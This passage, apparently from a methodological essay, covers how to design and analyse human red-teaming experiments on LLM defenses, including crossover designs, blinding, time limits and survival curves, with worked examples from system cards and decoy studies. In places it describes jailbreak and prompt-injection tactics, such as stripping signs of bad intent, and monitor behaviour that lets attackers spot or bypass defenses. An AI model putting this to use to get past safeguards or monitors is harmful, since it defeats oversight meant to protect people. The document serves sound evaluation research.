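Researchers can try to get most of the attackers' learning done before the trial. Kitchenham and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, recommend training participants intensively and tracking their improvement before formal testing begins. A red-teaming study could let people practice until their times level off. This takes hours that could have gone into the experiment, and the results then describe trained attackers. The practice model should not be in the comparison, since practice on the undefended model would teach tricks that suit it. Practice can't remove carryover from discovering a particular defense's weakness during the trial.

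Madeyski and Kitchenham suggest a related design as an alternative to the crossover, in which everyone does the same task first and is then split into groups. In red-teaming, everyone could attack a third model and then either the defended or the undefended one. All attackers would then start the comparison with the same experience, and researchers could use each person's first result to adjust for skill. With 20 attackers and the same assumptions as before, the standard error would be about 0.31. This is lower than the 0.36 of a first-period analysis but well above the crossover's 0.18, and half of the attack time is spent on a model that isn't part of the comparison.

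Researchers who want to measure carryover can add two more groups, one that attacks the undefended model twice and one that attacks the defended model twice. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) proposes this four-group design for tests on website users. The design lets researchers compare people who attack the undefended model after the defended one with people who attack the undefended model for the second time. With only the two usual orders, researchers can't distinguish carryover from a change in the defense's effect between the first period and the second. The four-group design is less precise than a crossover but more precise than giving each person one condition.

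The order is harder to balance with more than two models. One solution is a Latin square, a set of orders in which every model appears once in each position, so that practice and fatigue affect all models equally. The simplest Latin square shifts the list of models by one position for each new order. Below, U is the undefended model and 1, 2 and 3 are defenses.

| Attackers | Rotated Latin square | Williams design |
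|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | U, 1, 2, 3 | U, 1, 3, 2 |
| Group 2 | 1, 2, 3, U | 1, 2, U, 3 |
| Group 3 | 2, 3, U, 1 | 2, 3, 1, U |
| Group 4 | 3, U, 1, 2 | 3, U, 2, 1 |

In the rotated square, defense 2 comes right after defense 1 in every group that doesn't start with defense 2. If people learn a lot from attacking defense 1, defense 2 looks weaker than it is. A Williams design is a Latin square in which every defense comes right after every other defense equally often, a property that *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls balance. Redwood's contractors, who switched classifiers daily, each got their own random order, which produces this balance only on average.

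Balancing the order reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because no model follows itself. With four models, the comparison between a defense and the undefended model is off by a quarter of the difference between their carryovers, rather than half as in the two-period crossover. The invented example would give 22.5 minutes instead of 25. If each attacker repeats their last model in a fifth session, each model also follows itself once, and the carryovers cancel.

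These designs need groups of equal size, and a Williams design for an odd number of models needs twice as many orders as there are models. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha published an algorithm for constructing designs for security and software experiments with two to five versions of each factor. A more serious limitation for red-teaming is that the arithmetic above accounts only for the effect of the immediately preceding model. Attackers still remember a trick from three days ago, whereas a drug given three periods ago has probably left the body.

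### What happened when people attacked obfuscated code

Software researchers ran into these problems before red-teamers did. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works the same but is harder for a person to understand. Companies use it to slow down customers who want to cheat in an online game or avoid paying for a service. To measure its effect, researchers ask people to attack plain and obfuscated versions of the same program, just as red-teamers attack undefended and defended models. Such experiments are rare, and *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) calls it an open question whether short tests with non-experts on toy programs tell us much about real attacks.

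*The Effectiveness of Source Code Obfuscation* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2009) reported two experiments with 32 students on identifier renaming, a defense that replaces the meaningful names in a program with random ones. *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency of source code obfuscation* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) added three experiments, for a total of 74 students. These also tested opaque predicates, which add branches that the program never follows, though a reader can't easily tell.

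The students attacked a car-racing game and a chat program in two labs of up to two hours each. In each lab they answered two questions about the code and then made two changes to it, such as giving the car unlimited fuel or putting a false time on every message. The researchers tested the modified program to decide whether a change had worked.

No student attacked the same program twice, because someone who had found the fuel counter in the plain game would have known what to look for in the obfuscated one. One group began with the obfuscated game and then attacked the plain chat program, and three other groups covered the remaining combinations. Similarly, a red-teamer who has extracted a forbidden answer from the undefended model can ask the defended one to confirm it piece by piece, so each period needs new forbidden questions. But new targets differ in difficulty, which is why the student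 experiment needed four groups instead of two. The students found the game easier to change than the chat program, and obfuscation narrowed the difference.

Three of the five experiments compared obfuscated code with plain code. The table covers the two changes each student attempted, and the times are only for changes that worked.

| Students | Defense | Changes that worked, plain | Changes that worked, obfuscated | Minutes per success, plain | Minutes per success, obfuscated |
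|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| 22 doctoral | Renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 16 master's | False branches | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Renaming clearly helped protect the code. The doctoral students averaged 0.24 successful changes per minute on plain code and 0.07 on renamed code, a difference of 1.29 standard deviations. False branches slowed the students down but did not make them fail more often, perhaps because running the program reveals which branches it uses. Renaming may not work equally well everywhere. A newer experiment, *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), asked people to predict what short programs would output. With some kinds of renaming, people did about as well on the renamed Python code as on the original, or occasionally better.

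The other two experiments compared renaming directly with false branches. In one of them, bachelor's students completed only 2 of 38 changes, so that experiment was very unlikely to show a difference in attack success.

The first two experiments also show how quickly a within-subject comparison loses participants. Four of the 32 students missed the second lab, which left 28 whose two results could be compared. Others could not carry out the changes, so the comparison for those tasks included only 4 master's students and 17 doctoral students. Among the four master's students, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

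Ceccato and colleagues also tested for learning, and in their 2009 paper they found no significant difference between the first and second labs in either experiment. When they later pooled all five experiments, students answered questions about the code more efficiently in the second lab (p = 0.03). The gain was larger on plain code than on obfuscated code, though the evidence for this difference was borderline (p = 0.05). They found neither effect when students had to change the code. The 2009 samples were small, so the null result was weak evidence against learning.

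Ceccato and colleagues read the uneven gain as a sign that obfuscation limits how much knowledge people can reuse from one attack to the next. But everyone who worked on plain code in the second lab had attacked obfuscated code in the first, so the harder code may instead have been better training. In that case, the result resembles the second row of the invented example, where the crossover overstates the defense's effect. The scale may also matter, because the researchers measured correct answers per minute. If practice makes everyone 50 percent faster, the gain in answers per minute is larger on plain code because students start from a higher rate.

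Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, used the same four-group plan with 15 students and two lottery programs. Their defense, which merged several of a program's variables into one, cut the rate of successful attacks to about a sixth in both programs. Students finished the second task an estimated 9.5 minutes faster than the first, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24) with only 14 students left after the researchers excluded an outlier. The defense added an estimated 55 minutes, so a practice effect of that size could not explain the result. If a defense added only 10 minutes, task order would matter about as much as the defense.

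## Blinding and what attackers are told about the defense

Red-teamers who know that a model has a filter may attack it differently. Some will give up early because they expect to fail, while others will try harder because breaking a defense is more impressive than breaking a bare model. The difference between the arms therefore includes the effect of knowing about the filter as well as the effect of the filter itself. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people learn what they are facing after they are assigned. The usual remedy is blinding, which means keeping people from knowing which arm they are dealing with.

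### Attackers, judges and analysts

Blinding attackers to the defense keeps their expectations about it from changing how long they try and which tactics they choose. Redwood's rescaled threshold served this purpose. In the Gandalf game, by contrast, the level descriptions name the defense.

Judges need blinding whenever success is partly a matter of opinion. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) notes that human evaluators often struggle to agree on whether a reply is harmful. A reply to a request for help with plagiarism, for example, may contain only general information or enough detail to act on. Suppose a defense has no effect, and 100 attacks on each of the defended and undefended models produce 20 clear successes and 20 borderline replies per model. A judge who accepts half the borderline replies from the undefended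 model but only a quarter of those from the defended one will count 30 successes against 25. To prevent this, researchers can mix the transcripts from all arms and remove model names and stock refusal messages before anyone rates them.

Analysts decide which sessions to exclude, which extreme values to drop and which of several outcomes to emphasize. If they know which arm had the defense, they may unintentionally make choices that favor it. They can avoid this by working with arms labeled only A and B until they have made these decisions. Developers who test their own products have an obvious reason to take this precaution.

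### What reveals a defense

Even when a model's name is hidden, red-teamers can guess its defense from how it behaves. A filter may return the same sentence every time it blocks something. A second model that checks each reply before the user sees it adds a delay, and one that checks the reply as it is being written may cut it off halfway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes both arrangements for biological questions. OpenAI may withhold a flagged user's replies until a monitor has checked them, or interrupt a reply when the monitor detects something potentially harmful.

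Refusal rates can also reveal which model an attacker is facing. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, refused 34.2 percent of red-teamers' queries, while o1 refused 63.5 percent and o3-mini 56 percent. At those rates, 20 queries would draw on average about 7 refusals from GPT-4o and 13 from o1, so an experienced attacker could often tell the two apart.

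Researchers can remove some of these clues by using the same refusal message in every arm, delaying all replies equally and releasing only complete answers. But this can change the defense under test. If a reply breaks off after a particular word, an attacker can see which word triggered the monitor, and releasing only complete answers hides that information. Because many defenses work by refusing requests, blinding can't be complete, but it can remove clues that only the experiment provides, such as a label on the screen or a remark from the staff.

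To check whether blinding worked, researchers can ask attackers which arm they think they were in, with "don't know" as an option. A simple score for each arm is the share of attackers who guessed correctly minus the share who guessed wrongly. Suppose 12 of 20 attackers in the defended arm guess "defended," 4 guess "undefended" and 4 don't know. The score is (12 − 4)/20 = 0.4, but interpreting it requires the score from the undefended arm. If that score is also 0.4, it would mean that attackers could partly tell the models apart. If attackers in the undefended arm instead give the same answers as those in the defended arm, their score is −0.4, which would mean that most attackers suspect a defense whether or not there is one.

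When researchers ask attackers to guess whether they faced a defense, people who have failed for six hours will tend to guess that they did, perhaps only because the defense worked. Asking early, before most people have succeeded or given up, reduces this problem. Asking for reasons also helps, because if several people mention a four-second pause, the researchers have found a clue they can remove.

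### Side-by-side tests in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI published several blinded comparisons in its 2025 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For the o3-mini card, an interface sent each red-teamer's message to GPT-4o, o1 and a nearly final version of o3-mini, then showed the replies side by side without naming the models. The red-teamers rated how safe each reply was. Other red-teamers and an outside data-labeling company also rated the conversations. The table gives estimates of how often the first model in each pair would be rated safer.

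| Comparison | Rated by the attacker | Rated by other red-teamers | Rated by the outside company |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini over GPT-4o | 73.3% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| o1 over GPT-4o | 71.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| o3-mini over o1 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 49.9% |

All three groups preferred the newer models to GPT-4o, but the attackers' preference was about 10 points weaker. The attackers may have known better what information they wanted, or they may have rated less carefully while busy attacking. The choice of judge affected the size of the measured difference even though the models were anonymous.

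*OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) used the same kind of interface for conversations with images. Red-teamers picked the least safe reply. They tended to judge o3 and o4-mini safer than o1, and all the reasoning models safer than GPT-4o. The comparison grouped several versions of o3 and o4-mini together.

Twenty-five people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence, law enforcement and security tested GPT-5 by trying to get help planning violent attacks. They compared gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, with o3, and rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 63.7 to 66.5 percent). An interval that narrow would normally require about 4,500 independent ratings. Since only 25 people gave the ratings, the uncertainty about how another group of experts would rate the models is probably larger.

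A separate comparison on biological weapons, by people who held or were pursuing PhDs, gave 60.0 percent (53.2 to 66.9). OpenAI also had red-teamers work with one model at a time and try to score as high as possible on ten lists of dangerous information. The two models scored fairly similarly, with o3 often disclosing slightly more. The two results are compatible because a model can win most side-by-side comparisons by a small margin.

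Sending the same message to every model removes differences in attacker skill and in the order of models, but it keeps the attacker from adapting fully to each model. If o3 starts to comply and GPT-5 does not, the attacker will probably tailor the next message to o3, even though GPT-5 receives it too. These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of a defense, because the models differ in many other ways. They don't measure how often a model is unsafe, either. The o3-mini results, for example, include only conversations in which at least one reply seemed unsafe.

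The blinding was probably imperfect as well. OpenAI had trained o3 to refuse harmful requests and GPT-5 to give safe, general answers where possible, and it attributes GPT-5's advantage partly to this training. Red-teamers who had used o3 before might have recognized its style.

### OpenAI's experiment on reasoning time

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether o1-preview, an early reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, becomes harder to attack when it uses more computation on those steps. They varied only the amount of computation, across five levels, and the lowest level took the place of an undefended model.

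Forty red-teamers tried to get the model to break OpenAI's rules on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. The researchers hid the level from them and randomized the order of the levels. They also rotated the red-teamers between batches of work so that each level would face a variety of tactics.

The red-teamers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts at each level, 100 in total. The researchers reviewed these for variety and severity and recorded the average number of attempts per success. They then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four levels.

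| Computation level | Average attempts per success | Approximate standard error | Prompts from other levels that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 2.3 | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 3.4 | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 3.4 | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.9 | 19% |

The standard errors are not from the paper, but one can estimate them by assuming that every attempt at a given level has the same chance of success. The number of attempts per success then follows a geometric distribution. If its mean is m, its variance is m(m − 1), and the standard error for an average over 20 independent successes is

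√(m(m − 1)/20)

At the lowest level this is √(11.0 × 10.0/20), or about 2.3 attempts, and at the highest it is about 4.9. The two levels differ by 11.6 attempts, which is about two standard errors (√(2.3² + 4.9²) ≈ 5.5). Extra reasoning probably made the model harder to attack, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the measured doubling is about 1.1 to 3.7 times.

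We can't distinguish the three middle levels. They differ by at most 1.2 attempts, and the standard error of the difference between any two is about 5. Even the gap of 6.7 attempts between levels 4 and 5 is only slightly larger than its standard error of 6.0.

These calculations are probably optimistic because the 100 successes came from 40 people. Someone who finds a productive approach may succeed several times with variations on it, and the review for variety would remove only some of this overlap. The researchers collected a fixed number of successes per level, so slower attackers may have done more of the work at some levels. Redwood avoided this problem by equalizing time. Rotating people makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

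The transfer results support the same conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because level 1 (the lowest) and level 5 (the highest) were not tested on the same prompts. Prompts succeeded 17 percentage points more often against level 1, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors if the results are independent. Besides 60 shared prompts, level 1 was tested on the 20 that had beaten level 5, and level 5 on the 20 that had beaten level 1. Prompts that beat the hardest version may simply be better prompts. The gap amounts to about 14 successes, so the prompts that weren't shared could in principle account for all of it. Comparing the levels only on the 60 shared prompts would remove this problem.

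A prompt can also fail on another level by chance, because the model's replies vary. Rerunning each prompt on the level where it first worked would show how many of the failures were due to chance.

Zaremba and colleagues do not report testing whether the blinding worked. A model that reasons for longer normally takes longer to answer, so the red-teamers may have been able to guess the level of reasoning unless the interface hid the delay.

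### When extra reasoning helps

In automated tests, Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped most when the rules were clear. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring planted text meant to make it answer 42. With enough computation, the attack's success rate fell toward zero.

Extra reasoning helped little when the rules were vague. An AI attacker with up to 25 attempts per request needed only a few to get information related to a harmful question, however much computation the model used. Often it removed the sign of bad intent, for example by asking for an educational comparison of privacy tools. The model's rules allowed it to answer that question, so more reasoning couldn't help it refuse, but the automated judge still counted the answer as a successful attack. Expert human judges evaluated the red-teamers' attacks, which may be one reason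 the human experiment found some improvement.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 openly available reasoning models. They varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested the models on fixed sets of attacks. With the highest limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 75 percent of injected instructions, up from 35 percent, and protected a secret in its prompt about 80 percent of the time, up from 60 percent. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of harmful requests at every limit.

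These results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, more of it made things worse. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of injected instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20. The reason is partly arithmetic. If each token has a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is

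1 − (1 − p)^L

If each reasoning token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent over 100 tokens and 80 percent over 16,000. A model that keeps a password out of its answer may still write it in its reasoning. Extra reasoning can therefore protect a secret from attackers who see only the answer but expose it to those who can read the reasoning.

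### Defenses that depend on secrecy

Blinded tests also face the objection that real attackers learn about the defense over time. They share what they find, read technical papers and try the same product for months. Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. If a filter works only because nobody has figured out what triggers it, a short blinded test will overstate how well it performs after release.

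Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON depended on knowing that the defense ran the model twice. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, similar inside knowledge for its testing of GPT-5: the design of the monitoring system, the rules on biological content and the monitors' reasoning. The institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of defense, although OpenAI says the attempts would have led to a ban in practice. FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 80 hours attacking the model and found no complete jailbreak that still gave high-quality answers. The institute's inside knowledge may explain the difference, but so may the testers' skill or the time they had.

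Researchers can keep the benefits of blinding while telling red-teamers how a defense works, as long as they don't reveal whether it is switched on. They could describe a filter in full and have a computer secretly choose which sessions use it. The red-teamers would then know about as much as a well-informed criminal but couldn't adjust their effort based on whether the filter was on.

To measure how much a defense relies on secrecy, researchers can randomly assign both the defense attackers face and the description they are given, which takes four arms. In this invented example, each entry is the share of attackers who succeed.

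| | No description | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 60% | 60% |
| Defended model | 20% | 45% |
| Effect of the defense | −40 points | −15 points |

Here the defense's effect falls from 40 points to 15 when attackers know how it works. Statisticians call this 25-point difference an interaction. It is harder to measure than the defense's average effect because, with the same number of people, its standard error is twice as large.

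### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study used four such arms to test decoys, which are fake computers placed on a network to waste an intruder's time. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results. About 130 professional red-teamers took part, and the researchers believed this made it the largest experiment of its kind.

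Each person attacked an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. In two arms, the researchers added 50 decoys, which responded to scans almost exactly like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers warned participants in one arm with decoys and one without that there might be deception on the network, but did not mention decoys.

Participants played the role of a skilled group that already had a foothold in the network. They had a day to find weaknesses and gather information without spoiling later operations. The researchers set no specific target, because one would have changed what participants looked for. Participants worked alone behind dividers, and proctors read the instructions from a script.

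The study also had a second day, with a new version of the network. People who had faced decoys now had none, and those who had faced neither decoys nor a warning now had decoys. Nobody received a warning on the second day. The researchers could then study whether the effects lasted, but the second day was no substitute for separate groups because people could not forget the first day's warning.

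The main analysis covers 123 of the 139 people who took the full-day test. The researchers excluded the first session because of data collection problems, another because it started late, and one person who did not meet the entry criteria.

| Arm | People | Successful break-ins reported, average | EternalBlue alerts on real machines, average | People who copied valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
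| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

People who faced decoys reported fewer break-ins (p = 0.011) and triggered fewer alerts for EternalBlue, a well-known method of breaking into unpatched Windows machines (p = 0.014). The difference in copied files narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Attackers also directed much of their effort at decoys, and 52 percent of the commands that included a machine's address included a decoy's.

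The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although some people who received it without decoys blamed their failures on deception that did not exist. One wrote that the network "was filled with deception." Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warning did not work well because the simulated network had few of the faults and oddities that people might mistake for a trap.

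Attackers made the least progress when they faced decoys and had received the warning. The researchers conclude that decoys can work even when attackers suspect them, and perhaps work better. The evidence that they work better is mixed. The decoys' effect on EternalBlue alerts grew from −0.97 without the warning to −2.95 with it, but their effect on reported break-ins shrank from −6.1 to −2.9. Attackers who faced decoys did worse than those who didn't, with or without the warning, but the study doesn't establish that the warning made the decoys more effective.

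The warning also changed how people attacked. Warned participants touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned ones, and they used a common hacking tool to launch more attacks on decoys. But only 11 tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the other decoy arm. The quicker first contact could mean that the warning made the decoys worse at delaying people, or that people were hunting for the deception. The researchers chose the second reading because it fit their other results. Blinding the analyst to the study arms and defining progress in advance would have left less room to choose between the two.

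Two of the reported p-values also appear to be too small. The paper gives 0.0034 for the use of a stolen administrator account and less than 0.01 for the number of real machines attacked, but both test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.03. The results may also be less precise than an analysis of 123 independent people suggests, because the researchers usually put everyone in a session into the same arm and only 15 sessions remained after the exclusions.

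To check what participants believed, the study had raters score their answers from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception). The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without them. The warning made a smaller difference, 3.21 compared with 2.58, which was not statistically significant. The decoys' behavior made people without a warning suspicious, so they were not fully blind. Everyone had also learned before arriving that the exercise would measure how well defensive software worked.

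According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), red-teamers who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. The researchers randomized the decoys and the warning but not this belief, so struggling could instead have made people more suspicious.

Knowing about a defense can also distort how attackers judge their own performance. In the arm with both decoys and a warning, only 24.1 percent of people wrote a final report that focused more on failures than successes, slightly less than the 27.3 percent in the arm with neither. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warning stopped people from feeling responsible for failing. A study that relied on these reports would have missed most of the decoys' effect.

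The warning was too vague to show what would happen if attackers understood the defense. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. The researchers expect that decoys would be less effective if attackers knew which product a company used and how it had set up each decoy. Even a slightly more specific warning may change how attackers behave, since people in an earlier pilot study who were told to expect decoys began more slowly instead of rushing to find the deception.

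## Time limits, stopping rules and the outcome measured

Researchers must decide when each attacker stops. They can give everyone the same amount of time, have everyone continue until they reach a set number of successes, or let people stop whenever they like. The choice can change how strong a defense appears, even if the attackers and models stay the same.

### When attackers stop

With a fixed time limit, every attacker spends the same number of hours on each arm, as at Redwood. Feffer and colleagues found that limits for human red-teamers ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks across exercises.

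Stopping after a fixed number of successes gives more weight to people who struggle. Suppose Ann needs 10 minutes per success on the undefended model and Ben needs 30. The defense doubles Ann's time to 20 minutes and quadruples Ben's to 120.

| Rule | Undefended | Defended | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours each | 48 successes, 15 minutes per success | 21 successes, 34 minutes per success | 2.3 times |
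| 12 successes each | 8 hours, 20 minutes per success | 28 hours, 70 minutes per success | 3.5 times |

When each person needs 12 successes, the defense multiplies the hours the pair needs by 3.5. Ben works 24 of the 28 hours on the defended model, so this figure mostly reflects his difficulties. When both people get equal time, the defense cuts the pair's successes by a factor of 2.3. Ann produces 18 of the 21 successes on the defended model, so this figure mostly reflects hers. Both figures are correct. But someone who can't break the defended model at all will never fill a quota. If that person gives up and the researchers drop the unfinished quota, the results leave out the attacker against whom the defense worked best.

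Stopping at will mixes the strength of a defense with boredom. In Gandalf, a session ends when the player enters the correct password or stops playing. Pfister and colleagues measure security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attacker sessions that end without a success. Suppose an attacker needs m minutes on average to succeed and would lose patience after b minutes on average, and that both times follow the exponential distribution described below, independently of each other. The chance of succeeding before quitting is

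b/(b + m)

If m is 20 and b is 30, 60 percent succeed. A defense that doubles m to 40 without affecting patience lowers the success rate to 43 percent. A useless filter might leave m at 20 but bore people with identical refusals, so that b falls to 10. The success rate would then be 33 percent, making the useless filter look better than the defense that works.

Pay may also affect how long people keep trying. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, pay ranged from $38 for brief sessions to $2,000 for experts, and some exercises rewarded performance. A fixed time limit does not keep everyone working until the end. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), one of 20 participants asked to stop a 45-minute session ten minutes early.

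### How the time limit changes the measured effect

In the simplest model of attack times, a person who has not yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next minute. Attack times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of attackers who succeed within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average time to success. Suppose m is 20 minutes for the undefended model and 40 for the defended one.

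| Time limit | Succeed, undefended | Succeed, defended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 39% | 22% | 17 points |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 53% | 25 points |
| 120 minutes | 99.8% | 95% | 5 points |

The defense doubles the average attack time in every row, but the gap in success rates grows to a peak of 25 points at about 28 minutes and then shrinks. The gap is small at very short limits because few attackers succeed against either model, and at very long limits because nearly all do. At two hours the success rates differ by less than 5 points, but about 20 times as many attackers fail against the defended model (5 percent compared with 0.25 percent).

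Success rates from tests with different limits are therefore not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Rates are also not comparable when the number of attempts differs. If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of working each time, it has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The researchers sent plain harmful questions to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies more random. They got at least one successful answer to 83 percent of the questions. An earlier study reported 31 percent with one try per question, using a different judge.

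A time limit that suits one model may be useless for another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, the speaker says a jailbreak takes about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others. With a one-hour limit, most such experts would break the weaker models and fail against the stronger ones, so the test would reveal little about differences within either group.

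A long time limit is safer if the researchers record when each success happens, because they can then estimate the results under a shorter limit. The estimate is only approximate because people pace themselves to the time they have. Someone with two hours may spend the first ten minutes exploring, while someone with ten minutes will start attacking at once.

### Attacks that run out of time

When an attacker reaches a 30-minute limit without succeeding, the researchers know only that the attack would have taken more than 30 minutes. Statisticians call such a time censored. Leaving out censored attacks makes defenses look more alike than they are. In the invented example with a 30-minute limit, successful attackers take 11.4 minutes on average against the undefended model and 13.1 against the defended one. That is an increase of only 15 percent, although the defense actually doubles the average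 time an attack takes.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) limited attacks to 30 minutes. The average time for a successful attack ranged from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes across four defenses, and these times did not correspond to the success rates. Because the averages include only attacks that succeeded within the limit, they give little indication of how long the rest would have taken.

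Redwood avoided this mistake by dividing the total time spent on a classifier, including time on failed attacks, by the number of successes. In the example, 100 attackers on the undefended model would spend about 1,554 minutes and succeed 78 times, which gives the correct average of 20 minutes. The same calculation gives 40 minutes for the defended model. This method gives the true averages only because the chance of success stays constant over time.

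A survival curve needs no such assumption. It shows the share of attackers who have not yet succeeded at each moment. Suppose five people attack a model for up to 30 minutes. Three succeed, after 5, 12 and 25 minutes. One leaves after 15 minutes because of a family emergency, and one is still trying at the end. The curve starts at 1. Each time someone succeeds, researchers multiply the curve's current value by the fraction of remaining attackers who did not succeed at that moment. That fraction is 4/5 at 5 minutes, 3/4 at 12 and 1/2 at 25, when only two people are left. The product is 0.3, so an estimated 30 percent of attackers would not have succeeded after 25 minutes. Counting the person who left as a failure would have given 40 percent.

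This procedure, the Kaplan–Meier method, is unbiased only if people who leave have the same prospects as those who stay, as *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* explains. Leaving for a family emergency meets this condition, but quitting in frustration usually doesn't. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a similar case, in which patients change hospitals because their drug isn't working. Researchers can correct for this by giving extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left, but only if they recorded what made people likely to quit.

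Researchers can summarize the curve in one number, the mean time to success, by counting anyone who has not succeeded by the limit as having taken exactly that long. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define this measure as the area under the survival curve up to the limit. In the example, with a 30-minute limit, it is 15.5 minutes without the defense and 21.1 minutes with it. With a two-hour limit, it is 20 minutes without the defense and 38 with it. Because this measure also depends on the limit, Royston and Parmar insist that researchers state the limit.

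*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to an automated attacker and counts attack plans instead of minutes. The attacker tries up to ten plans per task, and a task that none of them breaks is censored. The summary measure adds up the share of tasks broken within one plan, within two, and so on up to ten. If the first plan breaks half the tasks and the rest are never broken, the total is 5. If the same half are broken only by the tenth plan, the total is 0.5, although the success rate is 50 percent in both cases.

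### Hazard ratios and curves that cross

The hazard is the chance of succeeding in the next minute among people who have not yet succeeded. In the exponential example, it is about 5 percent for the undefended model and 2.5 percent for the defended one. The hazard ratio is therefore 0.5 for any time limit, which makes it an attractive summary.

The hazard ratio rarely stays constant in a mixed group of attackers. Suppose half the attackers are experts who need 10 minutes on average against the undefended model, and half are novices who need 100. The defense doubles everyone's time. The hazard ratio starts at 0.5 but rises to 0.91 after 30 minutes, so the defense appears to have nearly stopped working. By then most experts facing the undefended model have succeeded and stopped. Experts make up 6 percent of its remaining attackers, compared with 21 percent for the defended model.

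*How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) shows the same problem with two invented cancer trials. Random assignment makes the arms similar at the start, but the people who remain in each arm may not stay similar. Dumas and Stensrud prefer survival curves and differences at fixed times, which compare everyone originally assigned. In the example with experts and novices, 60 percent of participants have succeeded against the undefended model after 30 minutes, and 46 percent against the defended one.

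The curves may also cross. Suppose defense A stops every attack for the first 20 minutes. By then attackers have worked out a general method, and they need another 10 minutes on average to make it work. Defense B has no such weakness but lets attacks through at a steady rate, and they take 40 minutes on average to succeed.

| Time limit | Succeed against A | Succeed against B | Mean time up to limit, A | Mean time up to limit, B |
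|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0% | 39% | 20 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 53% | 26 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 98% | 78% | 30 minutes | 31 minutes |

The curves cross after about 27 minutes. At 30 minutes the two outcomes favor different defenses, because more participants have broken A but it held participants off for longer on average. A developer worried about casual misuse might reasonably choose A, while one worried about persistent criminals should choose B.

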